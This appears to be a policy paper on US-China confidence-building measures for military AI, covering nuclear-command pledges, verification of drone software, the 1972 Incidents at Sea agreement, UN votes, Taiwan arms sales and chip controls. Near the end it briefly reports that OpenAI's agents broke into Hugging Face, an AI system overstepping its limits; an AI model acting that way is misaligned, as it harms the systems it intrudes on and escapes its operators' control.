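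A treaty on military AI is unlikely for now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model to three nuclear peers, and expects polarised politics in the democracies to obstruct treaties or prevent their negotiation. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that Washington would refuse agreements that constrain the parties unequally. He also linked strategic stability to verification and compliance, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A treaty on software would struggle to meet his standard.

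Ruhl suggests an older model, the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each side promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary". Each also promised to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. The agreement was binding, took effect on signature and had no inspections. Because each side chose its own safeguards, neither had to show them to the other. With very few changes, the clause on interference could cover AI agents in warning networks.

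### Lonergan's case for confidence-building

In November 2026, between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, Lonergan argued that the September agreements should be judged as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the two rivals more transparent and help them communicate. She describes a trade-off for both countries: AI could give them large military advantages, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", but both worry about AI's influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons. Arms control would require them to give up part of the advantage, whereas confidence-building measures address the shared worry without settling the competition. Lonergan doesn't expect the Cold War record to apply neatly, because today's rivalry and the nature of AI create new difficulties and new opportunities.

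One objection is that talks of any kind may help China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank, argued in July that the American and Chinese AI policies of 2025 both treated AI as a class of weapons that governments could count and cap. The institute sees AI as a general-purpose capability and says countries are competing for computing power, chip factories and talent. It says China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so Beijing benefits from slowing everyone else down while it catches up.

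Much of this supports Lonergan, since a hotline doesn't count or cap anything. The warning about delay would be serious if China demanded joint test standards before either side could field a new system, but a promise only to explain test procedures gives China no power to delay deployment.

The opposite objection is that confidence-building measures do too little. They leave every dangerous system in place, and a government can abandon them when they are most needed, as Beijing did with the military hotline in 2022. In Breaking Defense, Stokes, Scharre and Wallin propose that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify the nuclear pledge. Working that out is worth attempting for the nuclear rule, because one failure could be irreversible. Delaying the crisis channel until somebody found a way to verify it would make less sense. Lonergan's approach suits what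 the two governments might accept now, but it would be too weak for a ban on a weapon that one of them badly wanted.

### Why inspectors can't count software

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the missiles at a base and the warheads on a chosen missile, and each side monitored the other's silos by satellite between visits. Building a large hidden missile force would take years and leave traces.

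Suppose instead that two navies agree not to install software that lets their patrol drones attack without a human order. One navy has 500 drones and secretly installs the forbidden software on 25. Inspectors who examine 20 drones at random have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 25. That might deter cheating if the software stayed in place, but the navy could replace it by radio while the inspectors were on their way to the harbour and restore it after they left. The inspectors would then find nothing.

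Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint would show that a drone still carried the version they had examined. But they would have to examine that version first, and each legitimate update would change the fingerprint. The fingerprint also wouldn't reveal forbidden instructions sent to the drone from a computer on shore.

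More thorough inspections would reveal more about how to defeat the drone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Perry World House cites, attributes the rarity of arms control partly to this problem. Monitoring that would prove a state's compliance may also expose enough to make that state less secure.

Negotiators met a similar obstacle in early 1963, when the main difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban was the number of inspections each year (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. Drafters of AI rules can similarly regulate behaviour that the other side can observe, such as a drone's movements, and ask only for declarations about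 the code.

### What each side could still check

The amount of checking a rule needs depends on what a government would gain by breaking it. A leader would usually gain little by secretly automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and skipping safety tests might put a weapon in service a few months earlier. A ban on autonomous attack drones would need more checking, because the side that cheated might win a battle.

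Five methods could provide some evidence without giving the other side access to code.

| Method | Nuclear rule | Testing rule | Crisis channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | State who may decide on nuclear use and that no AI may approve an order | List the tests a system must pass before deployment | Name the offices at each end and the events they must report |
| Exchange of doctrine | Share an unclassified account of how officers confirm an alarm | Share test manuals | Share the duty officers' instructions |
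| Walk-throughs of procedures | Act out an invented missile alarm in a mock command post | Follow one completed test from plan to final report | Process an invented incident together |
| Observed exercises | Watch a staff exercise that uses invented data | Watch a drone lose contact and see whether it stops attacking | Run an unannounced drill and compare times |
| Joint review of incidents | Discuss the causes of past false alarms | Discuss accidents and how engineers fixed them | Go through every late, missing or disputed message |

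A government could break the nuclear rule by secretly installing an automatic launch mode. None of the five methods would reliably find it, because a host can demonstrate one procedure and keep another. The best protection is that leaders have their own reasons not to give up control of nuclear weapons.

A gradual breach is more likely. The rule might require officers to confirm an alarm with separate sensors, but after years of accurate AI warnings they might stop checking those sensors. Walk-throughs are more useful against this, because a government that must explain its procedure to foreigners every year has a reason to check that its officers follow it. Visitors can also time the officers during an exercise. If confirmation should take four minutes but the officers report an attack after 40 seconds, visitors should ask which step they skipped.

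Either country could cheat on the testing rule by preparing an unusually reliable drone for visitors, reporting tests that never took place or leaving out failures. Visitors could make a demonstration harder to stage by choosing the drone and the moment it loses contact. Even so, 20 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the drone's failure rate is below about 14%. An observed exercise can show that a test procedure exists and that the crew knows it, but not that the weapon is reliable. American law would also limit what PLA visitors could see.

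Perry World House points out that much military AI has commercial origins, so some of the standards and testing practices that govern it are already public. An agreement can refer to these more easily than to a classified programme. The testing clause could therefore name a published standard and ask each military to explain where it departs from that standard.

**The crisis channel** is the easiest to check because each side can see from its own records whether the other answered a test and how long it took. The channel mainly belongs to what Brookings calls preparedness regimes, which are meant to limit the harm if an AI crisis happens, as distinct from governance regimes, which are meant to make one less likely.

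The likely forms of cheating are failing to report a known incident, claiming for weeks not to know its cause, and switching off the crisis line. To expose the first two, each military could bring a list of unexplained intrusions and drone encounters to a yearly review. The other would answer each item with "ours", "not ours" or "we can't say". Some "we can't say" answers will be honest, because governments keep their spying secret. If one side gave that answer to nearly everything, the other would learn not to rely on its warnings.

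### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Such encounters led the two navies to negotiate, and in May 1972 they signed the agreement on incidents at sea. It required warships to keep well clear of each other and use agreed signals. They could not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges.

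The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement had no inspectors, but a captain could see a breach, photograph it and record it in the ship's log. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review the incidents. These reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983. The agreement renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave six months' notice.

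*US and China can show world leadership by safeguarding military AI*, a 2023 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, calls the 1972 US-Soviet agreement "highly successful" in reducing collisions and near collisions. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not deserve all the credit. The yearly reviews probably helped by letting officers complain to people who understood ships, away from the press, before a small incident reached national leaders.

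The precedent fits autonomous ships and aircraft in several ways. Each navy can watch how the other's drones move without seeing their software, and both want to protect their own vessels. Engineers may be able to correct drones more thoroughly than an admiral could correct a reckless captain, since one update can change how a whole fleet behaves, but a bad update can also spread the same fault to every drone.

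Rules that depend on judgment are harder to transfer to drones. The two navies never agreed on a fixed minimum distance in 1972, so captains decided for themselves what "well clear" meant. A drone's engineers will need a number, or at least a formula based on speed and visibility. Signals also relied on somebody on the other bridge to read them and reply. If a Chinese captain signals to an American drone, the message has to reach an operator who may be thousands of kilometres away, and nobody will receive it if the link is down.

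The risks are also different when a vessel has no crew. A captain who steers too close endangers his own sailors, but the owner of a cheap drone may be willing to lose it, and the other side may feel freer to seize or damage it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from waters off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. Beijing would have found it much harder to treat the capture of an American crew as a minor matter.

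The 1972 agreement also applied only on the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed. The Americans said they had a right to pass through. Similar disputes cover much of the South China Sea, and rules on safe distances can't settle who is entitled to be there.

The precedent is weakest under water and in computer networks. A captain may never see a submerged drone, and an intruding AI agent may leave logs that the victim can't share without revealing how it detected the intrusion. Annual reviews would still be useful for such cases, but the two sides would more often be discussing suspicions than evidence such as photographs.

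Washington and Beijing already have a similar text. In November 2014 their defence ministries signed non-binding rules on encounters at sea, and in September 2015 they added an annex on encounters in the air. They could now add one on uncrewed craft, which would be simpler than negotiating a separate agreement:

- An uncrewed craft near the other side's crewed ships or aircraft broadcasts a signal that identifies it as uncrewed and gives a radio contact for its operator.
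- It keeps a stated distance from them and does not point weapons or targeting radar at them.
- If it loses contact with its operator, it leaves the area by a route that both sides would recognise.
- Officers review breaches every year, and the meeting takes place even if other military talks have stopped.

Each side could check the first three from its own ships. Navies would probably refuse to make submarines and other hidden craft identify themselves, so the annex should apply only to craft that operate openly.

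### Bilateral rules and wider forums

A wider agreement could stop one state's restraint from giving others an advantage, but more governments would have to agree to the text. The United States sought wide support for its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, released in February 2023. More than 50 countries joined, Breaking Defense reports, but China did not. The first version included a clause on human control over nuclear decisions, but the text that states joined from November 2023 did not, so drafters can't assume that a wider agreement will keep its most important rule.

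The summits on military AI have lost support from both powers. China endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States supported the more detailed Blueprint for Action, but China did not. Neither country joined the declaration at A Coruña in 2026. A bilateral text could still borrow some of the summits' wording, provided it didn't require either country to endorse an entire summit document.

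The UN votes of 2025 show that a government can treat a principle very differently from the forum that adopts it. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that such systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The text, which is not legally binding, takes note of the Lima statement and urges others to make similar ones.

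The United States voted against the draft in committee on 31 October and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, and India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. In a separate vote on the paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda, the United States again voted against and China again abstained.

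On 1 December, the full Assembly adopted this resolution and two others on military AI. The counts are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained in committee; did not vote against in the Assembly |
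| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |

The United States opposed the general resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Its delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution's main addition was only three days of informal talks in Geneva, and its Dutch and South Korean sponsors described a gradual process with no fixed endpoint (UN Transcripts, 2025, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*). Russia objected in the same meeting that the text promoted a Western idea of "responsible use" and summits that not everyone could join.

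Klare sees the American vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. The United States already had a policy of human control over nuclear decisions, so it probably objected more to the UN's role or the language on disarmament than to the principle. The voting record doesn't include a reason for China's abstention. China may have accepted the principle and disliked the call to publish its policies, which would fit its secrecy about nuclear command, but this is a guess. The subject was due to return to the Assembly in autumn 2026, so a drafter should look for newer votes and explanations.

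These votes are a reason to start with a bilateral text. It needs no UN process, so it avoids the objection Washington gave, and Beijing can negotiate the wording. Chinese experts have also suggested direct talks. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, quoted in the South China Morning Post article, wrote in 2019 that both sides should clarify boundaries such as "whether AI should be used for nuclear weapons systems".

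The nuclear rule has the strongest case for later extension to other countries, because a false alarm in Russia could also draw in the United States and China. In Breaking Defense, the three CNAS experts propose that Trump and Xi broaden the pledge to other nuclear powers. The natural group is the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. In January 2022 these five jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, so they can agree on a short political statement. France and Britain already have policies on human control that go further than the Lima statement.

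Russia would be the hardest to persuade. It voted against the nuclear resolution, and it invaded Ukraine less than two months after the 2022 statement. The United States and China should therefore publish their own text first, in words that France and Britain could endorse, without making it depend on Russia's signature.

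## Dealing with the political obstacles

A bilateral text avoids the objections that Washington raised at the UN, but the two countries' other disputes could still block it. Some of these, such as Taiwan, have nothing to do with AI, and Beijing has suspended arms-control talks over them before. Others come from AI itself, because each government suspects that a limit would hurt it more than its rival.

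### Arms sales to Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, while the United States sells the island weapons and has a legal duty to help it defend itself. Beijing treats arms-control talks as something Washington wants, so it can withhold them to protest an arms sale.

On 17 July 2024 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China would "hold off" on further nuclear arms control talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, as Liang reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). American and Chinese officials had met for such talks in November 2023, and Washington wanted another round. It had approved four arms packages for Taiwan since that meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. The State Department replied that linking the two subjects "undermines strategic stability". As of December 2026 the two countries had not held another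 meeting on nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), although officials had talked quietly at other gatherings about American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing.

Taiwan may not have been the only reason. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, points out in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024) that Lin also complained about the general political atmosphere. The Americans had hoped to learn more about China's nuclear forces at the November meeting, and a senior official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". Kulacki is partly inferring Beijing's motives, but if he is right, a pause in arms sales would not have been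 enough to bring the Chinese back.

Beijing also applies the link selectively. Four months after it suspended the nuclear talks, Xi in Lima endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The leaders could still agree on a principle, but their officials were no longer holding the talks that might have turned it into rules.

Taiwan came up before or during each summit of 2026. In May, Xi told Trump that mishandling the issue would put relations "in great jeopardy", according to ChinaTechNews' *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). A $14 billion arms package, which would be the largest American sale to Taiwan so far, was awaiting Trump's approval. In September, China threatened to cancel Xi's visit to Washington if Trump approved new sales first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Trump did not approve any, and the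 visit went ahead. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi again told Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan and also called for human control of AI.

An $11 billion arms package from December 2025 is going ahead, and Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* suggests that delays may be due more to a shortage of manufacturing capacity than to politics. Trump may therefore not have been holding back the weapons to protect the summits. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Fakti.bg that a decision on the larger package could come after the G20 summit in December. If Trump approves it, Beijing may freeze military talks, as it has before.

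Limiting arms sales to Taiwan in return for a Chinese promise on AI would be a poor trade. Taiwan would lose weapons it can use, the United States would gain a promise it can't easily check, and Beijing would learn that suspending talks wins concessions. It would be better to get the crisis channel running, with its staff named and its first drills completed, before Trump decides on the arms package. Once both sides are testing the link every hour, abandoning it would be more awkward than putting off talks that have no date yet.

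Unofficial talks can preserve some of the work if the official ones stop. Kulacki writes that in March 2024 China sent 17 people to unofficial nuclear talks in Shanghai and insisted on a session for young scholars. One Chinese veteran of these talks told his organisation that he had "lost heart". Beijing still suspended the official talks that summer, so the unofficial ones are better at preserving expertise than at preventing a suspension.

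### Chip controls

American officials want China's help in making AI safer while also trying to stop China from getting the best chips for training it. China answers that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers.

The clearest example came just before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting such rentals. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China now need an American licence, and existing suppliers have 90 days to get one. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences. Data centres that only run recommendation systems for online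 shops and social media are exempt.

The rule affects the computing power that China rents abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this could make up a quarter of China's total computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Sources disagree on when the rule takes effect. Singh reports that it would do so on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, while Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, says it took effect immediately.

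Xi met Trump anyway, and China's account of the meeting included its call for closer coordination on AI. Chip controls therefore don't automatically prevent agreement between the two leaders. They may still make Chinese negotiators less flexible. The Diplomat suggests that earlier sanctions led Beijing to seek more concessions in the 2024 AI talks, though it doesn't cite anyone who took part. Beijing was also hosting the November summit, which it had good reasons not to cancel.

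Bessent wants to keep the military understanding separate from the dispute over chips. On CNBC he said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he promised tighter limits on chips. This approach is workable, but his own roles make it awkward for him to defend. He leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department helped write the chip rule, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Chinese officials may wonder whether a safety measure he proposes is meant to serve the dialogue or the chip restrictions.

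The other option is for Washington to allow more chip sales in return for Chinese limits on military AI. But the PLA could later abandon those limits with a software update, and Washington couldn't take back the chips that Chinese companies already had. Congress would also resist. Tang reports that the House has already passed a bill on remote access, and Cooper expects more bills on chip exports to become law in the coming months.

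Drafters should leave chip export controls out of the text and expect more of them during the negotiations. They could add one sentence to the incident procedure saying that neither side will use a warning as grounds for new trade restrictions. Without it, a Chinese officer who reports a faulty AI system might give Washington a reason to blacklist the company that built it. The sentence could not bind Congress, but it would give the officer's superiors one less reason to withhold the warning.

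### China's smaller arsenal and no-first-use

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. Beijing has usually wanted the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first. In October, after Trump said he was consulting China and Russia on denuclearisation, China's Foreign Ministry said it would be neither fair nor reasonable to expect China to join disarmament talks (UA.News, *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*). Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000.

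Washington is more worried about the growth of China's arsenal. The Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Trump said in November that China would catch up "within 10 years" (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). American negotiators have therefore pressed for transparency. But the side with fewer weapons has more to lose from transparency, because it relies partly on the other side not knowing where those weapons are. In October the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Agreeing to this would be a large change in China's usual practice.

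There was a small sign of movement in Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first. But the leaders set out no steps, and Cooper thought their statement only repeated what they had said before.

A rule on AI in nuclear command can avoid most of this dispute because it doesn't depend on how many warheads each side has. A country with 620 warheads can require a human decision as easily as one with 5,000. The exception is the proposed rule that officers must confirm an alarm with separate sensors, because waiting is more dangerous for a country that fears losing most of its missiles in a first strike. Beijing might reasonably ask for a shorter confirmation procedure than Washington's.

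China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it also wants other nuclear powers to make that promise. In 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do so with each other, by treaty or in a joint statement. The United States keeps the option of first use in extreme circumstances, partly to protect its allies, and it doubts that China would keep its own promise in a war it was losing. At the 2024 talks in Shanghai, Chinese experts assured the Americans that China would not use nuclear weapons first even in a war over Taiwan, but they can't guarantee what China's leaders would do.

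Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) that each side sees its own strategy as a response to the other's. Many Chinese analysts see the American interest in destroying an enemy's missiles before launch as preparation to fight and win a nuclear war. Americans describe it as a way to limit damage, and are similarly suspicious of China's unexplained buildup. The Arms Control Association's August 2026 report, *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance*, will not have reassured Beijing.

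If China makes a no-first-use pledge a condition of agreeing to a rule on AI, there will probably be no rule. The drafter can separate the two by stating in the joint text that a rule on who decides to use nuclear weapons doesn't change either country's policy on when it would use them.

China also has its own reason to want the rule against officers relying on AI alone to confirm an attack, because it would help China keep its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. A leader who retaliates against an attack that isn't happening has broken that pledge, whatever he intended. As China moves towards launching on warning, keeping the pledge will depend on whether its warnings are correct.

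### Who is in the room

Because the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, the officials running it mostly don't control the military use of AI. China's obvious office for the subject is the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which is responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. The Straits Times notes that Washington has no equivalent and divides the work among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

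This can delay decisions even when most of the government agrees. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Bessent said four agencies wanted to put it on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. In November, the White House got around the department on the wider question when the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the new chip rule and directed Commerce to issue it. A similar disagreement is holding up the unsigned memorandum on crisis communication, but in that case the White House is one of the parties.

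The National Security Council would be the best body to lead the American side on military AI, because it can ask the president to settle a dispute. The Pentagon should provide the deputy, since its officers would have to carry out the rules. The Treasury could keep the civilian dialogue.

In China, the problem is that it is unclear which senior military officers will stay in office. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Wang Houbin, commander of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Wang had held the post for about two years, and Beijing had removed his predecessor too. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department.

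Liu's case shows how this disrupts contacts between the two militaries. In December 2023 he spoke by video with General Charles Q. Brown, then the top American officer, in the first conversation at that level since Beijing cut off talks over Taiwan. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025. Within about two years of the call, both men were gone, along with whatever they had learned about dealing with each other.

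Purges may also make the remaining officers more cautious. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has little reason to sign a document with the Americans, or to acknowledge an unexpected message from them, unless his orders clearly require it. But Xi now faces fewer senior officers who could obstruct an agreement he wanted. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

An agreement should assign duties to posts rather than named people, and each side should tell the other within a few days when somebody new takes over a post. Both should keep a shared written record of the definitions and procedures they have agreed on, so that a new delegation doesn't have to start again. On the Chinese side, duty officers' instructions should come from the Central Military Commission, because an officer can safely follow an order that has Xi's authority behind it.

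### When restraint pays

Each government also fears that the other will gain from any limit. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Neither military would give up that speed if it expected the other to keep it.

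How much this fear matters depends on what the two sides are limiting. In the table below, 4 is the best outcome for a country and 1 the worst. The figures are illustrative and the same for both countries.

| What the two countries do | AI that can launch nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons in battle |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| This country automates and the other holds back | 3 | 4 |
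| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| This country holds back and the other automates | 1 | 1 |

A country that expects its rival not to automate nuclear launch does best by not automating either, because it scores 4 instead of 3. An automatic launch system could destroy its owner through a false alarm, and that danger outweighs any advantage over a rival that doesn't have one. But a country that expects its rival to automate does better by automating too. With these figures, each country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A joint statement helps by raising that estimate. Some leaders would say that an automatic launcher is a bad idea whatever the other side does, in which case the statement would only reassure them.

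Battlefield autonomy is harder. If each country ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), automating gets it a 4 instead of a 3 when its rival holds back, and a 2 instead of a 1 when its rival automates. Each country therefore does better by automating whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to both automating. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise however much it trusts the other.

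Repeated dealings can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose the two militaries deal with each other every year, and each will automate permanently once it catches the other cheating. The side that cheats gains one point in the first year and loses one in every later year. If the chance that the arrangement lasts another year is always above 50%, a cheating side can expect to lose more than it gains. This assumes that the other side finds out within a year. If discovery takes three years, the chance has to be above about 79%.

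In a war, the threat of losing future cooperation would do little to deter either side from breaking a rule, because there may be no future cooperation to lose. This supports Kahl's proposal to require human approval for the use of weapons in peacetime encounters, when the two navies expect to meet again soon and each can see much of what the other does. It also suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons in a war over Taiwan would fail when either side most wanted to break it.

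The payoffs can change, and a drafter should watch for facts that would change them.

| Fact | Effect on nuclear launch | Effect on battlefield autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A country comes to believe that a first strike could kill its leaders or destroy most of its missiles | Automatic retaliation becomes more attractive, even if the other side holds back | Little |
| Jamming regularly cuts the link between drones and their pilots | Little | Automating becomes more attractive |
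| Autonomous weapons often hit friendly forces or civilians | Restraint becomes more attractive | Restraint becomes more attractive |
| Each side can detect a breach within weeks | Restraint becomes safer | Restraint can last in peacetime |
| One side believes it is years ahead | Little | That side has less reason to accept limits |

The obstacle in the first row is the most dangerous because it could turn the easier problem into the harder one. If fear of a first strike raised the value of automating alone from 3 to 5, automating would be the better choice in the nuclear column too. AI that helps one country find the other's mobile missiles could create that fear without changing either country's launch procedures. A government that wants its rival to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons therefore has some reason not to make those weapons too easy to destroy, though the Pentagon would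 be reluctant to accept that.

The payoffs could also shift the other way if accidents with autonomous drones convinced both navies that the weapons were less useful near each other's ships than they had hoped. If automating while the other navy did not were then worth only 2, a navy that expected the other to hold back would prefer to do the same, and a joint rule would mainly have to reassure each navy that the other would hold back.

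### What the sceptics get right

A hotline or a promise about nuclear launch doesn't delay anything the Pentagon has said it wants to build, though some American critics, including the National Institute for Public Policy, think Beijing benefits from talks that slow the United States down. Their theory also doesn't fit well with China's suspension of talks in 2024, since a government that relied on talks to hold its rival back would be unlikely to suspend them.

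The sceptics have a stronger case when they warn about what Beijing might gain on other issues. According to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, China wants to use Trump's last two years in office to make limited arms sales to Taiwan the norm. Friendly talks about AI could help it do that even if they never produced a rule. Members of Congress who worry about this should look at the arms sales as well as the text of any AI agreement.

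Chinese analysts have the opposite suspicion, that Washington talks about safety to justify restrictions. They can point to the interview in which Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding, where he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear a ban on their openly available models. A Chinese contributor to the Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) complains that the United States "never took Chinese concerns seriously".

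American officials openly say they want to keep their lead, but that isn't a reason to suspect every safety measure they propose. Requiring human approval for a nuclear launch would not burden Chinese companies or give Washington new power over exports. Chinese negotiators could test each American proposal by asking whether the United States would accept the same duty for its own forces. A demand that China alone open its models to inspection would fail that test.

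A third group thinks vague pledges are worse than none because they create false confidence. Liao warns that without clear limits, fatal mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also says experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. That makes it hard to know whether a pledge covers the right decisions.

This is the most persuasive of the three objections. An American admiral who believed that Xi had accepted Bessent's account might assume that a person had ordered any Chinese drone attack, and treat an accident as an act of war. The pledge would then have made the crisis worse. There is no public evidence that either military has relaxed because of the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding, so the danger is mostly hypothetical for now. Governments can reduce it by telling their commanders in writing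 which statements are agreed procedures and which are only principles. The same guidance can warn them not to rely on a principle to predict what a particular Chinese or American drone will do.

### Why the summits still produced commitments

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and some commitment on AI followed each meeting. The commitment from the May meeting in Beijing is the weakest. A Guardian article, republished by ChinaTechNews as *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026), describes AI as "surprisingly absent" from those talks, although China said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue.

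Trump and Xi were able to make these commitments partly because neither had to cancel a weapon, change an export rule or settle anything about Taiwan. They also put off the decisions most likely to wreck a meeting. Trump left the $14 billion package undecided, and Xi did not use the chip rule as a reason to stay away.

Both men also wanted the relationship to look stable. According to the summary in Minval Politika, many Chinese experts expect American hostility to return after Trump leaves office, if not sooner, so Beijing wants achievements that a later president might choose to keep. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits China's readiness to agree to a dialogue, a channel and an action plan within three months. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dangerous" for the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers not to talk regularly.

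AI itself probably also played a part. It wasn't discussed in May but was a leading subject by September, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Trump had dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax", but after Shenzhen he was open to rules as long as they didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports.

These motives favour agreements that are quick and require little of either side, and several of them depend on Trump and Xi personally. If the Chinese experts are right about what follows Trump, negotiators have until January 2029 to finish anything that needs both leaders' approval. They should work first on the nuclear rule and the standing orders to duty officers, because scholars and engineers can keep working on test vocabulary after relations worsen.
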